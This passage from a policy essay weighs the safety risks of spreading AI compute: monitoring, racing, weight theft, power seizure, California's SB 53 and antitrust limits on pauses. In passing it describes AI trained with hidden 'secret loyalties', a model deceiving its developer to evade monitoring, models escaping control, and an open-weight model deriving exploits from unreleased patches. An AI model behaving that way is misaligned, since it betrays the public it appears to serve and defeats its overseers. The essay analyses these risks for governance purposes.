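Recent cyberattacks fit this view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorized access to models running on someone else's computers. Attackers who use either source don't need their own cluster, and their attacks increased while compute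 was highly concentrated.

The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost, and the NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. But an open-weight model can also work out how to attack a system itself. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to work out how to attack the flaws those fixes repaired. This cost on the order of $1,000, which would rent eight H100s for less than three days at $2 per chip-hour.

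More advanced hacking still seems to appear at the frontier first, as Pilz and colleagues would expect. In December two AI models completed the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models follow within three to ten months, defenders have about that long to prepare, but they may not use the time well. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported in September that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI favors attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can.

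Compute still matters for misuse. An attacker with more chips can run more copies of a model and attack more targets at once. Cloud providers and labs can also cut off a customer they catch, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on privately owned chips.

### More owners and more sites to inspect

Monitoring is most useful against dangers that require a large training run. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that regulators can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because only they can afford frontier training. The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many stages of AI production have only one to three.

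In the data-centre audits Belfield describes, operators would send auditors anonymized reports of how customers use their chips. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating. Inspectors could later visit the sites to check the reports.

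Spreading compute across more sites makes inspections less effective. Suppose inspectors can visit ten sites every three months. If there are only ten large sites, they will visit each one during any three-month training run. If there are a hundred and the inspectors choose at random, a secret three-month run at one site has a 90 percent chance of finishing without a visit.

The number of data centres affects inspection more than the number of owners does. If a court divided Amazon's cloud into two companies, inspectors would have the same data centres to visit and one more company to deal with. New national clusters would add both more sites to visit and more governments to deal with, and a foreign government may refuse to let inspectors in.

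Monitoring could become less effective even if nobody spreads compute on purpose. Belfield's proposals assume that frontier models will keep needing enormous data centres, and he accepts that the proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. Kembery expects models to become smaller, easier to hide and easier to improve after training. Rules based on compute thresholds would then fail to cover them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer whose model falls below the threshold mostly judges for itself whether the model is safe to release.

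### Racing and the price of compute

Competition may also lead developers to spend less on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of how the price of compute affects this choice. In it, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer with 60 percent of total performance has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and its prize. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost. The model's two central equations are

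performance = B × (performance compute)^β,

safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ.

The safety odds are the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive a developer's compute is, while α and β measure how fast the results improve as compute increases. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

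If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − βθ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with odds of 49 to 1, a 2 percent risk of disaster. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 35 to 1 and the risk rises to 2.8 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 58 to 1 and the risk falls to 1.7 percent.

Developers in a race respond to what the others do, so they don't simply double everything. Jensen and colleagues computed the spending levels at which no developer would gain by changing its own. They found that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues have little evidence about which is true of real AI systems. They cite an experiment in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they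 grew, but making a chatbot polite may be much easier than making a more powerful system safe.

Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to a single developer can reduce safety, because the developer spends part of the money on performance and its competitor cuts corners to keep up. A very large subsidy makes everyone safer, because the competitor can no longer keep up and the favored developer can be careful without losing its lead. Even subsidizing the developer that most fears a disaster can backfire, since its less cautious competitor may respond by taking more risks. In this model, a government that wants to support a responsible lab with a modest amount of public compute might do better to give it either none or a great deal.

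The favorable result for very large subsidies is also an argument for centralization, but it depends on the assumption that developers care only about winning. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing for performance even if no rival were behind it. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, so it covers the effect of cheaper compute but not of a new competitor. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general.

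Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) asked whether all Western development of artificial general intelligence should take place in a single project, which in practice would be American. Their essay, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They expect a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

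They are less sure about the race between the US and China. An American project with all the country's chips could move faster and build a longer lead, which would give it time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to hold the US back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large government project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

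One reader replied that if centralization slowed AI down, that would be an advantage, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control AI. Hadshar and Davidson called this reasonable, but they would prefer a deliberate focus on safety to a general loss of competence.

### More places to steal a model from

A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the benefit of a very expensive training run. The American research institute RAND defines five levels of security for AI labs. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company yet met level three, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the highest levels are meant to withstand the most capable states.

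If each of five labs had a 10 percent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single lab with the same security. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign states would probably attack it earlier and with more resources. If this raised the chance of theft to 40 percent, centralization would barely reduce the risk. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit. However, it could draw on the government's best security, which separate companies would get only if the government provided or required it. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, but they cannot tell whether theft would be less likely.

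A lab can increase AI risk by using more cloud providers, even if no new lab enters the market. A provider needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so each additional provider adds places where someone could steal them. Anthropic became less dependent on Google and Amazon by adding Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, but this probably also made its models harder to protect.

Open-weight models limit what a thief can gain by stealing a frontier model. If the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the frontier, the theft gives a criminal roughly that much of a head start. A few months could still matter a great deal to a government in a close race.

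### Seizure of power and other risks of concentration

Overthrowing a government normally requires the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. Hadshar and Davidson consider this the main argument against a single project. Such a project would have no Western competitor with similar systems and no commercial reason to sell its best model, so its leaders could keep that model for themselves. It would also work so closely with the US government that neither could easily restrain the other.

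The leaders might also train the AI to favor their interests while it appeared to serve everyone, which Hadshar and Davidson call a "secret loyalty". Few people outside the project would have the skill and the motive to expose it. If AI then made the economy grow explosively, the people who had seized power might be able to keep it permanently.

The law could place safeguards on a single project, for example by limiting its political spending or letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. A company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, but a monopoly could ignore its rules if nobody was strong enough to enforce them.

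Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. They think how well projects are designed and regulated matters more than how many there are. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it much more likely would worry more about whether anyone can control AI than about who does. Racing between projects could make it easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems, since a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip internal checks.

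Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several, not 5 with 50. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each competitor has an even chance of exposing an attempt to seize power. One competitor would give a 50 percent chance of exposure and four would give 94 percent, so another 45 could add at most about 6 percentage points. In the many-actors calculation, the risk of an accident rises from 2 percent for one organization to 10 percent for 5 and 64 percent for 50. On these assumptions, the first few competitors provide most of the protection against a seizure of power, while each additional one adds to the risk of an accident. Both arguments could therefore be right about different numbers of labs.

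Using several independent AI models instead of one makes a failure easier to survive when it harms only the failed model's users. In Narechania and Sitaraman's example of hospitals that all use one model, a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw is a 2 percent chance that every hospital has the problem at once. If the hospitals split evenly among five independent models, each with the same 2 percent risk, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to about 10 percent, but a single flaw affects only a fifth of the hospitals, and the others can take over some of their work. The expected number of affected hospitals is the same in both cases. Having more models doesn't help against an accident that harms everyone whichever lab causes it, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can shut down.

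Spreading compute also doesn't guarantee variety. A hundred companies that adapt the same open-weight model will all inherit its flaws.

University groups can check the AI labs' models with the modest compute the NAIRR already offers, if the labs give them access. Rival labs have more expertise and equipment for this, but they have a commercial interest in what they find. Publicly funded researchers can look for problems that all the labs share and prefer not to discuss.

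### Research clusters, new competitors and sovereign projects

The effect of spreading compute depends on who receives it and how much they get. The table shows whether each risk would likely rise or fall, compared with leaving ownership as it is.

| Risk | Research clusters far below the frontier | New frontier competitors created by antitrust | Sovereign frontier projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs escape monitoring | Little change | Slightly up | Up |
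| More people can build or run dangerous models | Slightly up | Up if a newcomer publishes its weights | Up if the state publishes the weights |
| Racing | Little change | Probably up | Up between countries |
| Theft of frontier models | Little change | Up | Probably up |
| Seizure of power | Little change | Down | Down between countries, up within each |
| One error affects everyone | Slightly down | Down | Down |
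| Too few outside checks | Down | Down | Down only if other countries can examine the models |

Research clusters have the most favorable balance of safety benefits and risks. Their users cannot train a frontier model, so they put no pressure on OpenAI or Google to hurry, and the clusters hold little that a spy would want. A malicious user could adapt an open-weight model there, but could do the same on rented chips without explaining the project to reviewers. The clusters would also let more outsiders test the labs' models. The main exceptions are small specialized models, particularly in biology, because a research cluster may already be powerful enough to produce dangerous ones. The access effect will make the same machines more capable every year, so a cluster that is harmless in 2026 may need supervision by 2030.

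The effect of antitrust depends on the remedy. If a court separated Google DeepMind from Google's cloud business, the number of frontier labs and data centres would stay the same. Monitoring could even become easier, because the cloud business would no longer have its own lab whose training runs it might want to hide. If a remedy instead helped a sixth lab reach the frontier, the total risk in the many-actors calculation would rise from 9.6 to 11.4 percent. If the stronger competition also raised every lab's p from 2 to 2.5 percent, the total would be 14.1 percent. In this example, the change in the existing labs' behaviour adds more risk than the new lab does.

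The benefit of a sixth lab is also modest, since five labs can already expose one another. It would be much greater if the industry were about to shrink to one or two labs. The safety case is therefore stronger for remedies that keep several labs independent than for those that try to create many more. Nondiscrimination rules that only make compute cheaper for smaller labs could raise or lower the risk. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the direction depends on θ, whose value nobody knows.

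A sovereign frontier project raises more of these risks than a research cluster. One of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 100,000 H100-class chips, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, three times the reporting threshold in Biden's order. If its operators divide it among hundreds of start-ups and researchers, it will be more like a large research cluster. But a government that reserves it for one national model adds another developer to the race, and no regulator has authority over all the countries taking part. Hadshar and Davidson note that racing is harder to regulate across borders, which strengthens the case for centralization. But they add that merging projects from several countries would concentrate power more than merging American ones.

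The project would protect its country against a foreign company or government that controlled the leading AI systems, but it could leave citizens more exposed to their own government. A state that owns the country's only frontier model and employs the people who are supposed to inspect it has many of the features that Hadshar and Davidson fear in a single Western project. Whether citizens would be safer overall depends on how well their courts, parliament and press can restrain the government.

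## Ways to spread compute and keep safeguards

A government that gives away computing time can attach conditions to it, so public compute is the easiest place to combine wider access with safety rules. Sastry and colleagues list allocation as one of the three main uses of compute policy, along with making AI development visible and enforcing prohibitions. A government could use allocation to advance beneficial kinds of AI ahead of harmful ones, or to redistribute development within and between countries. A public cluster could do both by serving universities and giving safety researchers priority.

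### Conditions on public machines

Public programmes currently set most of their conditions for purposes other than safety. The NAIRR pilot's reviewers judge feasibility, readiness and need, and a competent plan to build a hazardous protein model could pass on all three. The pilot requires its users to publish openly, and EuroHPC requires the same of companies. Open publication justifies the public expense, but it is dangerous when the model is hazardous. A safety review would therefore need the power to approve a project while restricting what its team releases.

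Identity checks are easy to add, because applicants already describe themselves and their plans. Operators could tie each login to one person and look for jobs that don't match the approved project. These checks keep a malicious user off the public machine, but a rejected applicant can still rent compute from a private cloud unless private clouds run the same checks. A model that takes as much compute as AlphaFold needs about 70 hours on one H100, which costs $140 at $2 an hour.

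Limits on the size of a training run are also simple to enforce. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to

10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million chip-hours.

A limit on the chip-hours each project can use would stop a project from training a near-frontier model on a research cluster. Operators already count chip-hours, so they could enforce the limit without inspecting anyone's work. They would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve, though, to keep the same capability out of reach. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, the limit should fall to about a seventh of its original level in two years.

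A compute ceiling cannot screen out small dangerous models. The sample university course in the NAIRR's guidance uses 3,000 chip-hours, more than forty times as much as AlphaFold took, so a limit low enough to stop an AlphaFold-sized run would also stop the course. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the danger from such models but advise governments to leave small-scale compute out of compute controls, partly to protect privacy. Project review on public machines can catch some dangerous projects with little intrusion, since applicants already have to explain their work, but the reviewers need to know enough biology to recognize a problem.

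Security rules matter most when outside evaluators test a lab's unreleased model. A research cluster normally holds little worth stealing, but it becomes a target once a lab puts a frontier model's weights on it. The operator could set aside a locked-down part of the cluster for these tests, or the evaluators could query the model on the lab's own servers. Using the lab's servers is safer, but it lets the lab control what the evaluators can see.

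Reserving time for safety research takes little of a public supercomputer's capacity. Five percent of JUPITER, the EU's fastest machine, is 1,200 chips, or 10.5 million chip-hours a year. Getting a million answers from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 140 chip-hours, so the reserved share would be enough for roughly 75,000 such tests a year. A lack of staff and of permission to test closed models would limit safety researchers long before a lack of chips did. Research that trains or modifies large models would use up the time faster.

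### What California's SB 53 joins together

California's SB 53 combines safety duties for AI labs with a plan for public compute, called CalCompute, which is still unfunded. The duties depend on two thresholds. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a lab can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages.

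Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They also send summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

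All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A lab that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model might therefore have nothing to report under this clause. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

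Employees are a second source of information. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial catastrophic danger from its activities to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowers matter because companies write their own frameworks and may redact trade secrets from the published versions, so an outsider could easily miss a broken promise.

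In principle, SB 53's two parts, CalCompute and the labs' disclosure duties, could support each other. Researchers on a public cluster could check what the labs publish and use those disclosures to decide what to investigate. The legislature found that transparency can advance competition as well as accountability. But SB 53 gives CalCompute's users no right to test a lab's model, and it exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. The labs' duties also don't depend on CalCompute, so the two parts currently have little connection beyond being in the same bill. Requiring large labs to let vetted public researchers test models before release would connect them.

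The revenue threshold leaves a gap in the safety rules where new competitors are most likely to appear. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, which a start-up with rich investors and no sales could afford. Such a company would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The exemption keeps paperwork from protecting incumbents against competition, but policies meant to bring new labs to the frontier could produce labs with fewer duties than OpenAI. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

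### Separate clouds as checkpoints

AI Now has argued that separating cloud providers from model developers would make it clearer who is responsible for safety. This is partly true, because a contract between two independent companies has to state who secures the servers, who investigates abusive customers and who can shut a model down. Inside Google, the same decisions can remain informal, and an executive responsible for both cloud sales and model releases may sacrifice one for the other.

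But a contract can also divide responsibility so finely that nobody accepts it. If a thief copies a model from a rented data centre, the lab may blame the provider's physical security, while the provider blames the lab's handling of passwords. If a customer misuses a model bought through Amazon's marketplace, Amazon knows who the customer is, but the developer knows how the model works. These companies are already separate, and that doesn't settle which of them should have noticed the problem. A law can assign that responsibility whether or not the companies are separate. SB 53, for example, requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, regardless of who owns the data centre.

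The case for separation is stronger if the aim is to have an outside company that can report on labs' training runs. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading labs in December 2025, and they ran mostly on chips owned by their own companies. A regulator who asks Google's cloud about Google's training runs is asking a company to report on itself. If all labs had to rent from independent providers, another company would know the size and timing of each large run. A rule that only barred cloud providers from owning labs would miss Meta, which has no cloud business. To cover Meta, regulators would have to take the more drastic step of barring model developers from owning data centres.

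An independent provider would have no model of its own to protect, but it would still want to avoid losing customers by reporting them. Suppose a provider earns $400 million a year from a lab and expects to lose that business if it reports a suspicious run. If the regulator discovers one in four unreported runs, the fine must exceed $1.6 billion to make reporting the more profitable choice. Routine reports on every large customer would work better than reports triggered by suspicion, because a lab could not escape them by moving to another cloud.

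The provider would also see less than an integrated company does. It can measure chips, power and network traffic, but the lab's engineers know what they are training. Measurement is harder when a lab uses several clouds. If a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is divided equally among four providers, each sees only 3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold in SB 53. Monitoring several independent clouds therefore requires a central office that collects and adds up data from all of them.

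### When competitors agree to slow down

More independent labs could mean more racing, and the labs could respond by agreeing on limits. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown and for an exemption from the usual prohibitions on cooperation between competitors. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why lawyers might advise a lab not to join such an agreement without an exemption.

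Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so the companies lose whatever their motives. An agreement between competitors to restrict output is a standard example, and a pause is formally an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

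Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them, but no lab can count on this.

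EU law raises a similar difficulty, which Hua and Belfield examined in a 2021 paper on cooperative AI development. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on technical development as an example. It allows exceptions for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers share the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. A shared safety test could qualify, but a pause in development would be harder to justify because its purpose is to slow progress.

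The legal risk depends on how the labs design a pause. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other labs stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. If the labs sign a contract with one another, they risk per se liability. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output. Features such as verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

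Lawsuits are no longer hypothetical. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. An allegation doesn't show that any agreement existed. It does show how large the exposure could be, because winning plaintiffs in American antitrust cases receive three times their losses. If a delay cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million. (The numbers are invented.)

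Fear of liability also affects more modest cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason labs don't cooperate more. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals, so it is hard to tell how much cooperation the law has prevented.

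### Exemption, guidance or a public rule

The labs' critics distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". Others shared his suspicion, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but still want structured safety talks. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, rejects self-regulation and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

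An antitrust exemption can be narrow. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow one for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, and a similar law could cover the sharing of warnings about dangerous model behavior but not of release dates. Companies can also register research joint ventures with the government, which limits antitrust damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

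Guidance would be quicker than legislation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, and they later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, called replacing the old guidelines "key to promoting certainty", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include a safe harbor for AI safety and security in the new guidelines.

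In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about this choice. Most rejected an exemption, and many favored guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would soon be asked to accept other political goals.

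Federal guidance does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so a favorable letter would not have prevented September's lawsuit. Labs could reduce that risk by cooperating through a standard-setting organization, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp recommends in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He expects labs that agreed directly on a pace to choose the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be slower than the best one for society. A standard sets a test instead of a release date, and any lab that passes may release its model.

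Courts usually accept such standards if the procedure is fair. For example, they upheld an organization's construction rules for commercial refrigerators because a manufacturer that complained could not show discrimination or clearly unreasonable conduct. Hovenkamp also describes a case in which the procedure failed. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's vote to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, and plastic conduit spread rapidly once the association reversed itself. The five largest AI labs could similarly write a standard that excludes a sixth, for instance by requiring a security system that only a very large company can afford.

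A government could also set the limit itself. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, because a lab that stops at a legally required threshold is obeying the law, not conspiring with competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei has proposed a step in this direction, mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Labs may lawfully lobby together for such a rule even where they could not agree on it privately.

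| Approach | Who sets the limit | Legal protection for labs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The labs, within terms set by Congress | Against the lawsuits that Congress names | Could shelter a cartel |
| Agency guidance | The labs, within terms set by the agencies | Against federal agencies | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Standard-setting organization | Its members and experts | Usually a rule-of-reason review | Members can exclude a rival |
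| Public rule | A legislature or regulator | Following the law is not a conspiracy | Slow to write and update |

Guidance or a narrow exemption seems sufficient for sharing warnings and test methods, because neither activity keeps a product off the market. A pause does, and if the danger is serious enough to justify one, it is hard to see why the companies that profit from AI should decide when it starts and ends. A public rule would also bind labs that refused to sign a voluntary agreement, which matters more as compute spreads. If each lab independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 77 percent with five labs and 60 percent with ten. An American rule would not bind a Chinese lab, though. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also indicates that Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition itself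 as a protection against AI risk.

### Changing the model instead of the owner

Some safeguards work regardless of who owns the chips. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

The removal doubled Kimi's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Kimi still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

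Filtering has one advantage over monitoring customers, because it continues to work after somebody downloads the model. An attacker can try to reverse it by training the model further on the missing material. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, this would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is about 420 chip-hours, or $840 at $2 an hour. A larger model would cost proportionally more, and the attacker would still need good data and some expertise. The price is low enough that filtering will deter casual users much more than organized criminals. It is also less useful for specialized biology models, where the hazardous data may be the data that makes the model useful to medical researchers.

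A developer can add protection by testing a model before publishing its weights. It could give defenders access first, or keep the weights private if the tests go badly. These choices depend on the developer's policy and on laws about release, so splitting up Amazon's cloud or funding CalCompute would not change them.

### Too much control or too little

Some opponents of monitoring think that any version strong enough to work will concentrate power again. The cost of compliance is the mildest form of this problem. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, a lab with $60 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03 percent of it, while a lab with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Thresholds like those in SB 53 protect small labs but leave them less supervised.

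The power to stop a training run is more dangerous than the power to demand reports. An office that only receives reports could leak or misuse commercial secrets, but one that can switch off chips remotely could cripple a company that had offended the president. Sastry and colleagues include remote enforcement among the possible uses of compute policy. They also describe multiparty control, which would require several parties to approve a risky run. If any three of five independent bodies could authorize it, no single body could block or favor a lab. But this would offer no protection if the same government appointed all five. Sastry and colleagues also recommend adding procedural safeguards and limiting advance controls to risks that justify them. The most familiar safeguard would be a right to appeal to a court, although a lab that wins after a year may already have fallen behind its competitors.

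People who worry more about catastrophe make the opposite objection, that wide access defeats any monitoring. One unsupervised cluster may be enough to cause a disaster, and more clusters become capable of it as training takes less compute. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, in about 28 months JUPITER will need only 12 days to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Regulators would have to lower their thresholds and supervise many more owners, or accept that they would no longer know who was training such models.

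This objection is weakest for public research clusters, because their operators know what each project is supposed to do. It is much stronger for open-weight models and for private clusters in countries that refuse inspections, but not funding university compute wouldn't address either of these.
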